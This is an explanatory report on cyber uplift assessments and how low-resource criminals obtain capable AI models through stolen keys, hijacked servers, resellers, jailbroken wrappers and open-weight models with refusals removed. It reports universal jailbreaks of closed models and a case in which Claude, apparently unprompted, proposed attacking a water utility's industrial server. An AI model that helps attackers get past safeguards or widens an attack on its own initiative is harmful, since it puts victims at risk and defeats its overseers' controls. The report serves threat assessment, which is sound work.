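# How access to AI models differs between state hackers and low-resource criminals, and what cyber tests should assume

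## What is a cyber uplift assessment, and why does it matter which model the attacker can reach?

A cyber uplift assessment measures how much an artificial intelligence (AI) model adds to what an attacker can already do against computer systems. These assessments cover large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which handle program code as readily as prose. The same model can be used to find a weakness in a network, whether to repair it or to break in. AI companies, government institutes and outside researchers therefore test new models on hacking tasks, and the results inform decisions about whether to release a model, to whom and with what restrictions.

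An intelligence service has trained staff, years of preparation and a large budget, while a lone fraudster may have a laptop and a few hundred dollars. Attackers also differ in which models, and which versions of them, they can get. An otherwise careful assessment can still be wrong about an attacker if it tested a version that attacker would never use.

### Uplift as a difference

Cyber uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with an AI model than with the tools already available without it. In the simplest case it is one success rate minus another. Write *p(a, c)* for the share of attempts in which attacker *a* succeeds with version *c* of a model, and *p(a, 0)* for the share in which the same attacker succeeds without the model:

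uplift(a, c) = p(a, c) − p(a, 0)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a group of low-skilled criminals tries to break into the networks of small firms. Without the model, they succeed in 10% of attempts. With the version the developer sells, which has safeguards against misuse, they succeed in 12%. With a version that lacks those safeguards, they succeed in 25%. The uplift is 2 percentage points with the version on sale and 15 with the unprotected one. Over 1,000 attempts, that means 20 extra break-ins with the first and 150 with the second.

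Suppose that one criminal in ten can get the unprotected version and the rest use the product. The group then succeeds in 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 25% = 13.3% of attempts, an uplift of 3.3 points. If nine in ten can get it, the uplift is 13.7 points. Both estimates use the same hacking test and differ only in the guess about access.

The 10% baseline needs as much care as the other figures. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a baseline in which attackers get no useful help from AI, and draws mostly on statistics from before criminals widely adopted it. Amazon's safety policy, by contrast, counts only what a model adds beyond other publicly available research or tools. The choice of baseline can change the measured uplift from positive to zero. If a free model already raises the criminals in the example to 18%, a product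 that would raise them to 12% adds nothing, because they will keep using the free one.

Success rates also measure only part of what attackers gain from AI. Murray and colleagues distinguish efficacy uplift (a better chance that an attack works) from volume uplift (more attacks) and target uplift (larger or better-defended victims). A state team that already succeeds nine times in ten can raise its success rate by at most 10 percentage points, however good the model, but it might run three times as many operations with the same staff. Murray and colleagues modelled nine attack scenarios and found no consistent tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

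*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured uplift in real people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, commissioned it from RAND, an American research organisation. Of 157 participants, half worked with leading AI models of 2025 and half without AI, on chains of hacking exercises that covered an attack from start to finish. On the easiest chain, the uplift was 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for participants with technical training. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, so chance could account for them, and almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI.

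Half of the participants with AI ran into refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. So the 18-point figure, however reliable it is, applies to chatbots with their safeguards on. We don't know how much higher it would have been without refusals.

Companies attach consequences to uplift results in their safety policies. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an association of large AI developers, almost all the cyber thresholds in these policies concern uplift. Several depend on whether the uplift is "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the industry has no agreed definition of "significant". People who disagree about whether the right figure is 2 points or 15 can therefore appear to disagree only about what the word means.

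### Weights, and what happens to safeguards when a developer publishes them

A language model consists mostly of numbers called *weights*, which training adjusts until the model performs well. The finished weights hold nearly everything the model has learned, and they are expensive to produce. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited a reported $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. RAND put the cost of running a trained model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes (four tokens make about three words). Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights pays to run the model but not to train it.

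A closed model's weights stay on the servers of its developer or a partner, and customers send in text and receive text back. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and modify them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lays out the partial arrangements between these two as a spectrum and draws the critical line where the weights become public. Once that happens, the developer cannot recall the copies and can no longer update its filters, watch how people use the model, cut off a customer or shut the service down.

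Whether a safeguard against misuse still applies after a model's weights are published depends on where the safeguard sits. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, and that training is part of the weights. On their own servers, they also run filters, often separate and smaller models, that check what users send and what the model returns. They monitor accounts there too, which lets them find and ban abusive customers. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, banned 832 accounts for breaking the cyber rules in its usage policy between March 2025 and March 2026. Developers also repair their systems when someone discovers a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to help with requests it was trained to refuse.

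Of these layers, only the trained refusals are built into the weights, and basic techniques can remove them cheaply, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. A user who runs the model on a private machine can leave out the filters and has no account to ban, and the developer can no longer patch a jailbreak. Developers may be able to build in another protection by leaving certain material out of the training data. AISI cites early evidence that this can keep a model from learning harmful abilities, though it is unclear how precisely it works in practice. Hacking seems a poor candidate for this method because it shares so much with ordinary programming.

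An attacker who chooses an open-weight model gives up some capability, though perhaps not much. AISI reported in July 2026 that DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro was comparable on cyber tasks to Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model five months older.

A closed model's safeguards can also be bypassed. AISI found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of malicious request, for every system it had tested. Of two leading models released six months apart, one took an expert 10 minutes to jailbreak and the other took more than seven hours. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which developers defend most heavily, and AISI often found other kinds of request much easier to get through. The jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of an equally capable model without safeguards. In the invented example above, the 12% describes people who lack the skill or patience to find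 a jailbreak. A criminal with a good one moves most of the way from 12% to 25% for as long as the jailbreak works and the account stays open.

### RAND's five levels of attacker

If the answer varies with the attacker, testers need some way of sorting attackers into tiers by skill, headcount, money and time. RAND's report on model weights, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, has supplied one. It defines five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, each of which covers operations up to roughly a given size. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions:

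| Level | RAND's title | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Prior resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with some limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
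| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from a variety of professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and other state resources |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access from decades of work |

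The steps between levels are uneven, with the budget growing a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and again from OC4 to OC5. The leading cyber nations can each run more than 100 operations a year at OC4, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. RAND treats the levels as thresholds along a continuum, and each level includes the capacities of those below it. The levels' titles are only examples of who might belong at each level, and the full definition overrides them.

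Nevo and colleagues developed this scale to work out how well an AI company must protect its weights against thieves. They did not cover misuse of a model through its ordinary service. Other researchers have since applied the scale to misuse. Murray and colleagues use it to label their scenarios, from OC1 phishing (tricking people with fraudulent messages) to OC5 espionage.

The borrowed categories mostly work, but they don't fit perfectly. OC3, for example, includes insiders such as a senior researcher at the AI company. Such a person is relevant to a study of theft, but has little in common with a ransomware gang when the question is who will use an AI model to attack a hospital.

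The levels also describe operations rather than organisations, as Murray and colleagues point out. They therefore define an OC3 actor as one who would perform operations at OC3 level at most. The distinction matters for access because an organisation running a small operation may still have a restricted model. If an intelligence service spends $5,000 and two weeks of one officer's time on a phishing campaign, the operation is OC2 by size, but the officer may be using a model that no OC2 criminal could reach. The table has no column for model access, though its scale of the ability to steal weights partly reflects the ability to obtain a model without safeguards.

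### The model condition

A test result applies to a *model condition*, the exact combination of model, safeguards, modifications, tools and spending that the testers used. People often shorten this to "the model scored 40%", but changing any part of the condition can change the score.

Even a model's name is not precise enough, because developers save successive versions of a model, called checkpoints, under one name. In May 2026 AISI reported on a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had offered only to selected users. AISI tested it on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where the attacker already has a foothold and nobody defends. In 3 of 10 attempts, the new checkpoint completed a range that no model had completed before.

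Tools and spending also matter. Testers use prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training to draw out a model's full ability, which they call *elicitation*. In two weeks of elicitation, AISI raised one leading model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI's best set-up also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one used, so an attacker with only the unoptimised set-up would pay nearly eight times as much for the same result.

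Safeguards can make a score hard to interpret because a refusal can look the same as a failure. If a model refuses half of the tasks and solves 40% of the others, it scores 20%, and a reader can't tell from that score whether a version without refusals would score 20% or 40%. Some testers avoid this problem by using a helpful-only model, an internal version that the developer trained to follow instructions and never trained to refuse harmful ones. AISI notes that the versions it receives sometimes have different safeguards from the public ones.

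The exercises from the human trial show how much a change in conditions can affect the results. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer by themselves. They used the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models with simple prompts that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and intervened only when a process hung. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, a fiftieth of the OC1 budget. The challenges included some that nearly all participants given eight hours and a 2025 chatbot had failed to solve.

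Two parts of the condition had changed, the models and the way they worked, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The targets were also passive, with nobody trying to stop the attack. Even so, by April 2026, anyone who remembered the trial as "AI adds little on these tasks", without the condition, was mistaken.

Zhang finds that developers routinely leave their assumptions about attackers unstated when they assess a model before release. Murray and colleagues do state theirs. They assume that every attacker has complete access to the model's dangerous capabilities, either by getting round a closed model's safeguards or by modifying an open-weight one. For an amateur with $1,000 this gives a ceiling, and whether amateurs come anywhere near it is an empirical matter. It depends on which of these routes to a model are open to them:

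- an account with a closed model's provider, under a real or a false name, with or without a jailbreak
- somebody else's account or access key
- a tool from an underground forum with a model behind it
- an open-weight model, as published or with its refusals removed
- a vetted access programme, which gives approved users a version with fewer restrictions
- theft of a closed model's weights
- a model that a state trains or adapts for itself, or that a developer supplies to it

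## How do low-resource criminals get hold of capable models?

Low-resource criminals, roughly OC1 and OC2 on RAND's scale, usually use models that somebody else has trained rather than building their own. The security company ReliaQuest points out that an effective hacking tool is expensive to build, and that criminals face the same bills, errors and integration problems as any other developer. Some criminals open an account with a commercial provider, while others use someone else's account or server, buy access from a reseller, or pay for a branded "hacker AI" on a forum.

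Most of the evidence comes from security companies, which see real attacks but have a reason to exaggerate the threat because they sell protection against it. Many of the prices and user numbers come from people who sell criminals access to models, and they have even more reason to exaggerate.

### Ordinary accounts

The simplest route is to sign up for an AI service as an ordinary customer. The criminal pays the normal price, or sometimes nothing, because many services offer free trials. This gives them the current public model with its safeguards on, so they have to pass the work off as legitimate or find a jailbreak.

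*Dark AI* (2026), by the Russian security company BI.ZONE, analysed more than 7,400 posts about AI on underground sites and found that over 77% concerned ways around the restrictions of public models. Posts peaked in December 2025 and January 2026, after a run of major releases that included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, said in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (July 2026) that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models, which he said still take a lot of expertise and computing power.

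For a criminal, the most useful commercial products are coding agents such as Claude Code. In August 2025 Anthropic described an extortionist, labelled GTG-2002, who stole data using Claude Code, which any customer could buy. ThreatDown, a company that sells computer security, reports in *Cybercrime in the age of AI* (2026) that the criminal automated the scouting of targets, the collection of passwords and the break-ins. The targets included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Global Initiative, an organisation that studies organised crime, gives 17 targets for what appears to be the same case, although it dates the attack to September 2025, after Anthropic's report.

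Agents save criminals a lot of labour. In May 2026 the security company Sophos found an attacker in a customer's network running about 12 agents through a commercial coding assistant. According to Sophos' *AI セキュリティ 2026 年版* (2026), the agents wrote malicious software and tested it against three security products, each agent on its own virtual machine. In days, they produced about 80 modules and more than 70 ways of avoiding detection, which would have taken weeks by hand. The attacker then used the results to steal data and deploy ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

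A model can also supply knowledge that the attacker lacks. In early 2026, someone with no background in industrial control systems used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against several Mexican government organisations, including a water utility in Monterrey. Inside the utility's office network, Claude identified a server that managed industrial equipment as important and proposed an attack on it. ThreatDown reports that Claude did this without being asked. The attack failed. Security Buzz's *Criminal AI Is Easier to Find—and Harder to Monitor* reports that Dragos, an industrial security company, found no evidence that the attacker reached the equipment.

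Agents make mistakes too, and an operator who doesn't understand the work may miss them. Axios reports that in a ransomware attack named JadePuffer, a single hacker had agents do most of the work, including negotiating with the victim. A model may have made up the bitcoin address for the ransom, and the attack encrypted the data irrecoverably. A ransomware business can't last long if its victims can't pay or recover their data.

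Access through an ordinary account ends when the provider notices the misuse and bans the user. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All the cyber cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models. This is only partly reassuring, because a provider can count only the misuse it detects. Criminals also had little time to use Fable 5, which first went on general sale on 9 June 2026 and was unavailable for most of the rest of that month.

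A banned user can come back under another name. *Free tokens for sale*, a study by Okta, which sells login systems, reports that Anthropic said in April 2026 it would check the identity of some new customers with a government document and a live selfie. These checks make new accounts harder to open, which also makes other people's accounts more valuable.

### Stolen keys

Programs reach a commercial model with an API key, a long string of characters that identifies which customer to bill. Anyone who has the key can use the account without a password. A session cookie, the small file that keeps a browser logged in, can give a thief much the same access. Customers leak keys by leaving them in public code and mobile apps. Criminals also collect keys and cookies in bulk with infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved credentials from infected computers.

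Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined one batch of infostealer data posted on Telegram on 2 August 2026. The batch, a free sample meant to attract paying subscribers, held files from 5,871 infected machines. It included 561 different Anthropic session cookies, 164 of which had not expired, and 24 working API keys for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter.

Okta's conclusion that most of the infected machines held AI-related logins depends on counting Google's general login, which opens Gmail as well as Gemini and was on 4,144 machines. Anthropic cookies were on 404, about 7% of the total, and at most one in 245 infected machines had a working key. An unexpired cookie can also fail, for instance because the provider has spotted the theft and logged the user out. Still, this was a fairly small batch, and it was free.

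When a thief runs a model with a stolen key, the key's owner gets the bill. Okta lists three recent victims of AI theft, who lost nearly $1 million, $600,000 and $25,000. A thief with the right key could use $600,000 of model time, sixty times the total $10,000 budget of an OC2 operation, so an attacker's own budget is a poor guide to how much computing the attacker can use.

Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist, someone who hacks for a political cause, who ran a campaign entirely on stolen keys for a month in spring 2026. The hacktivist targeted European political parties, media and think tanks, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. The requests were harder to notice because they were mixed with the key owners' legitimate traffic. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private, used one victim's key for about three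 weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic says such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, but this is an investigator's judgement, as nobody ran the same campaigns without AI for comparison.

Some sellers have built products around stolen keys. Bitsight, a threat-intelligence company, tracked thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February through August 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* describes one tool Bitsight found, MONST3R-AI. The buyer enters stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, sets a spending limit and supplies a list of targets, which an agent then probes for weaknesses. The seller hosts no model. The seller's own dashboard showed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but Bitsight could not verify that figure, and a "finding" may be trivial.

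Help Net Security writes that this set-up sidesteps the provider's safety training. A stolen key changes who pays and who gets banned, but it doesn't by itself stop the model from refusing the same requests. A thief who wants help with those requests needs a jailbreak or a pretext, just like someone with an ordinary account.

A stolen key gives a criminal only the access its owner had. A Russian-speaking criminal, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020, stole keys from an AI vendor and then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The criminal said the goal was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but tried more than a dozen approaches and failed every time.

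A thief loses access when the key's owner or the provider notices the extra use and cancels the key. Owners can also cap spending on a key or restrict which internet addresses may use it, which may make a stolen key of little use from the start. Anthropic's cases suggest that without such limits a thief may keep access for weeks.

### Hijacked servers

Some attackers look for a model that its owner has left open to the internet, which they can use without paying. People who run an open-weight model on a private server sometimes forget to set a password. According to the cloud security company Sysdig, researchers have counted roughly 175,000 exposed servers that run Ollama, a popular program for this purpose. That count doesn't measure the quality of the models. A server on somebody's desktop may hold only a small model, while an unprotected gateway to a company's paid accounts can give access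 to the best commercial ones.

In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec set up a honeypot, a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service and recorded what visitors sent. One group sent it the complete instructions for a hacking agent, evidently believing that a real model would carry them out. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* reports that the agent was supposed to scan for targets, break into common web software, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. It was to continue for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human, with about 74 tools available.

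The honeypot logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most of the visitors were only looking for model servers, trying stolen keys or probing for configuration files, so the total is not a count of attacks like the one above. Because the honeypot carried out none of the instructions, Symantec learned what the operators wanted a hijacked model to do, but not whether one could do it. The small models on many private servers would probably lose track of such a task long before step 100,000.

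Other researchers have seen hijacked models in use. On 12 June 2026, Sysdig observed an attacker using an exposed model to direct an automated hacking tool. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days on a honeypot run by the security company Pillar, and traced some of the activity to an operation that sold hijacked access through a marketplace. An attacker keeps this kind of access until the owner closes the server or adds a password. There may be no provider monitoring the requests, and the owner may never check them.

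### Resellers of cheap access

Okta found more than half a dozen services on underground forums and messaging platforms that resell access to commercial models. Sellers typically take 70% to 90% off subscription prices. One service, Poison Claude, offered Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 models for 5–15% of the official price per token. According to its website, it kept prices low by using the free credit that cloud companies give new customers, which is $100 at Amazon. It pooled many such accounts and passed its customers' requests through them.

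At those rates, an OC1 operation's $1,000 budget buys about $6,700 to $20,000 worth of Claude. The hacking exercises that Claude Code solved for less than $20 in the RAND experiment would have cost at most $3.

A configuration mistake exposed Poison Claude's own count of 881 customers, 872 of them active. It is unknown how many were criminals. Users in China often cannot buy American models directly, and Okta found that Chinese-language resellers appear to outnumber the smaller English-language criminal ones. Much of this market seems to be people who want an ordinary coding assistant for less money.

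Cheap access to open-weight models is for sale too. Bitsight found a reseller, CloseRouter, that charged $0.053 per million input tokens for GLM, a Chinese open-weight model. The official service charged $1.12, about twenty times as much.

Buyers take several risks. The reseller can read everything they send, including any plans for a crime. It can also advertise a leading model and supply a cheaper one. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold discounted "Claude" access and secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. The group's software also stole customers' real Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. Okta describes a vendor who charged $40 for a "created" account with an AI video service and falsely promised that it would turn into a paid membership after the trial. BreachForums, a criminal forum, had already banned that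 vendor for defrauding customers.

Reseller access tends to end without warning, when a provider finds the fraudulent accounts and shuts them down. The better-organised resellers connect to several providers, so they can move customers from one to another. Takedowns have been partial. After Okta reported Poison Claude, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, placed a phishing warning in front of the main site. As of 16 July 2026, Cloudflare had declined to act against a second address belonging to the same service.

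### Branded "uncensored" tools

Sellers advertise the best-known criminal AI products, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, as models without restrictions. Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic study of these products in *Malla*. They searched 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, dated November 2022 to October 2023, and identified 14 commercial services. Adding free public projects brought the total to 212 malicious applications. They obtained nine of the commercial services, seven by paying and two as free samples, and looked for the underlying models in the source code and network traffic.

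The researchers mostly found well-known models behind these tools. BadGPT and XXXGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Evil-GPT and WolfGPT ran on older OpenAI models. FreedomGPT pointed to an unrestricted version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2. The researchers also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access to any of them. They calculated that WormGPT still took in more than $28,000 in two months.

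The services that did work could be useful to a criminal. Lin and colleagues found that DarkGPT and EscapeGPT produced malicious code that compiled and evaded detection by VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs. Malicious code from these services cost $5 to $199, compared with $399 from a traditional malware vendor.

Later investigators found a market that looks much the same:

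| Tool | Price | What researchers found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT, 2023 | €109 a month | Paid for, never delivered | Lin and colleagues |
| BadGPT, 2023 | $120 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Lin and colleagues |
| Evil-GPT, 2023 | $10 | An older OpenAI model | Lin and colleagues |
| WormGPT 4 | From about $220 for lifetime access | A jailbroken model, source code also for sale | Unit 42 |
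| KawaiiGPT | Free | A public project with about 500 contributors | Unit 42 |
| Service whose code leaked | $60–700 for services of this type | An open-weight Mistral model | Positive Technologies and ITMO |

The clearest evidence about one of these businesses comes from its leaked code, which the Russian security company Positive Technologies and researchers at ITMO University examined. Kommersant reported their findings in *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700*. More than 4,000 people had registered with the service, but only about 200 had bought access. The service used an ordinary model from the French company Mistral, and the model drew its answers from public articles on cybersecurity. The advertisements promised automatic network scanning and viruses that change their own form to avoid detection, but the service had neither feature.

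This was a single service, and perhaps a worse one than most. But the gap between its registered and paying users is a reason to be cautious about larger user counts. A breach of WormGPT earlier in 2026 exposed the details of about 19,000 users, according to Help Net Security, and it isn't clear how many of them had paid.

In June 2026, ThreatDown examined four sites from the outside: WormGPT, Kriminal, DadGPT and Xanthorox. It read the code the sites sent to visitors' browsers, their security settings and their address records. The sites relied on well-known companies, including the model developers Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. ThreatDown concludes that most criminal AI is a wrapper around a jailbroken mainstream model, a marked-up resale of a legitimate service, or a fraud that delivers nothing. It calls models that criminals have trained from scratch "vanishingly rare".

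The method shows which companies a site connects to, but not which model answers a particular request or, as Security Buzz points out, whether the suppliers knew about their customers. Still, other companies reached similar conclusions. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* found that by the end of 2025 the market had settled on services that sell jailbroken access to commercial models. Rapid7 (2026) describes a mix of wrappers, chat bots, open-weight models, stolen accounts and hijacked keys.

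If a wrapper uses a commercial provider's model, the provider can, in principle, easily cut off all the seller's customers at once by banning the seller's account, at least until the seller opens another. A tool based on an open-weight model stays available as long as the seller keeps it online. KawaiiGPT's code is public, so copies can remain available after any takedown.

### Do the branded tools give criminals anything special?

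Two accounts give more weight to the sellers' claims. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT. According to Digital Watch's *Underground AI tools marketed for hacking raise alarms among cybersecurity experts*, Unit 42 sees a shift from simple jailbreaks to specialised products, some of which appear to use models with extra training on malicious software. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) goes further and claims that ready-made tools trained for cybercrime, which criminals could run on their own machines, were widely available by the first half of 2026.

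Extra training of this kind is possible with an open-weight model, but it is hard to show that it produced a model better at hacking than the original. Unit 42's own tests suggest that it did not. Security products could still detect much of the malware that these tools wrote, and the malware was less advanced than the code in some recent attacks that used AI. Flashpoint's claim would be stronger if a criminal tool beat its own base model in a test on the same hacking tasks.

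The tools do save trouble. Sophos' *AI in the underground* found forum members asking each other for help with basic set-up. Someone like that may gladly pay a seller who finds a jailbreak, repairs it when it fails and accepts cryptocurrency. ThreatDown gives the price of one such tool, GhostGPT, as $50 a week. According to Unit 42, a novice also no longer has to know a term like "lateral movement" and can simply ask how to find the other computers on a network.

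A cyber uplift assessment therefore rarely needs to treat a branded tool as a separate model. A wrapper around Claude can do no more than Claude with a good jailbreak, and the service built on Mistral could do no more than Mistral. Products like MONST3R-AI are an exception because they add software that lets the model act, which changes the model condition. But such software is also available for free. Anthropic found both the hacktivist and GTG-50020 using public frameworks such as PentAGI.

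Interest in the branded chatbots may already be fading. In Bitsight's sample, mentions of them fell 8.7% between February and August 2026, while AI-related discussion as a whole grew 45%. Jailbreaks remained the largest topic and grew by about three quarters, and mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply. Changes in mentions don't necessarily reflect changes in activity. Mentions of ransomware fell 49% over the same months, apparently in part because police had shut down forums or gangs had moved to closed channels.

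Download counts are similar evidence, with a similar weakness. In July 2026 ThreatDown counted 6,644 models with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and more than 22 million downloads of them in 30 days. These counts don't show how many criminals use the models, because one person or automated system can download a model many times, and many people want an uncensored model for reasons unrelated to crime.

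Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found forum members at every skill level exploring models they could run themselves, because they wanted to avoid moderation, account bans and monitoring. Some installed variants dating from 2023, accepting a model far weaker than a $20 subscription would have given them because no company could take it away.

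## What does it cost to run an open-weight model without its safeguards?

An attacker who wants a model that no company can take away has to run it on hardware they can access and get past any refusals its developer trained into it. Much of the evidence on these two steps concerns GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) launched in August 2026, and its predecessor GLM-5.2, from June. The weights are free, but running them takes expensive hardware, though the attacker doesn't have to own it.

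### Memory and quantization

A model's weights have to stay in fast memory while it runs, because it reads them again for every token it generates. Developers commonly store each weight, or parameter, in 16 bits (two bytes), so a billion parameters take up 2 GB.

The table covers two sizes because reports of GLM-5.3's size differ. The model reportedly has 743 billion parameters, about as many as GLM-5.2, which has about 744 billion according to Tom's Hardware and 753 billion according to The Executive Brief's *GLM-5.2 crushes GPT-5.5 on long-horizon coding, costs 1/6th on API*. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* refers to a model of 320 billion parameters, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* puts the weights at 306 GB with 8 bits per parameter, which would fit a model of about that size. The lower figures may belong to GLM-5.3-Flash,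 a smaller version.

| Bits per parameter | Memory for 743 billion parameters | Memory for 320 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,486 GB | 640 GB |
| 8 | 743 GB | 320 GB |
| 4 | 372 GB | 160 GB |

An ordinary laptop has 16 or 32 GB.

Quantization stores each of a model's parameters in fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number only 16, so quantization rounds each parameter to one of the values still available. The model needs less memory and often runs faster, but the rounding slightly changes its output. The loss of quality is usually small at 8 bits. At 4 bits it depends more on the method and the task, and a model that still chats fluently may get worse at long documents or complicated code.

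Lower precision could hurt performance more in agentic hacking than in most tasks, because errors accumulate across steps. One of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network has 32 steps. If a model completed each step 99% of the time at 16 bits and 98% at 4 bits (invented numbers), its chance of completing all 32 would fall from 72% to 52%. Real agents can notice a mistake and try again, so the true effect may be smaller. Still, testers can't assume that a 4-bit copy would match the full-precision model's score.

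The machine also needs working memory for the text the model is processing, and longer text needs more. Tom's Hardware allows roughly as much for this as for its 306 GB of weights. Adding 300 GB to the 8-bit version of the larger model brings the total to a little over 1,000 GB. Eight of Nvidia's H200 GPUs, the specialised processors Tom's Hardware has in mind, hold 1,128 GB between them.

### Renting the hardware

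Tom's Hardware puts the price of such a machine in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. Neither an OC1 operation, with a budget of $1,000, nor an OC2 operation, with $10,000, could afford to buy one.

Renting is much cheaper than buying. Renting eight GPUs at $2 an hour each costs $16 an hour, or about $11,500 for 30 days. Tom's Hardware found one H200 for rent at $3.79 an hour, and eight at that price would cost about $21,800 for 30 days. Cheaper GPUs often have less memory, so eight of them may hold only a 4-bit copy of the model.

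An OC2 operation can't afford a full month at either price, but it may not need one. Its $10,000 would pay for 26 days at the lower price or nearly 14 at the higher one. The OC1 budget would pay for 62 or 33 hours, which is a fair share of an operation that lasts only several days. But that would leave no money for anything else, and an amateur might waste many of those hours getting the model running. A month's rental would take 1% or 2% of an OC3 gang's $1 million budget.

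### Paying by the token

An attacker can also avoid renting a whole machine. Z.ai and other companies host open-weight models and charge by the token, as Anthropic does for Claude. These companies can spread the cost of the hardware over many customers.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the cost of one run, in which a model uses up to 100 million tokens to try to work through a simulated company network. The last two columns show how many such runs the OC1 and OC2 budgets would pay for.

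| Model | Cost of a 100-million-token run | Runs for $1,000 | Runs for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | about $85 | 11 | 117 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 | 21 | 217 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | 840 | 8,403 |

AISI based these costs on the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so customers may pay a different price. Quality may differ too, since a host can serve a quantized copy under the model's usual name. The GLM-5.2 figure does fit the estimate in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that the model costs about half as much to run as its closed rivals.

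A cheap run is poor value if the model gets stuck early, as V4-Pro did on this network, so AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. These ratios may not hold for harder tasks, which the models solve less reliably.

An earlier comparison found that a closed model was cheaper. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that in 2025 tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), OpenAI's GPT-5-mini matched or beat DeepSeek V3.1 and cost about 35% less on average, counting retries and other overheads. The models have changed since then, and CAISI used a small, cheap closed model, whereas AISI used Anthropic's expensive Opus line. A criminal who already has a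 jailbreak for a small closed model might save nothing by switching to an open-weight one.

In Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, a researcher gave the Flash version public information about two known flaws, one of them in the Chrome browser, and the model combined them into a working attack. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that this took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of the model's time, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. The researcher was a professional who knew what to ask for, so an amateur might well need more time and more failed runs.

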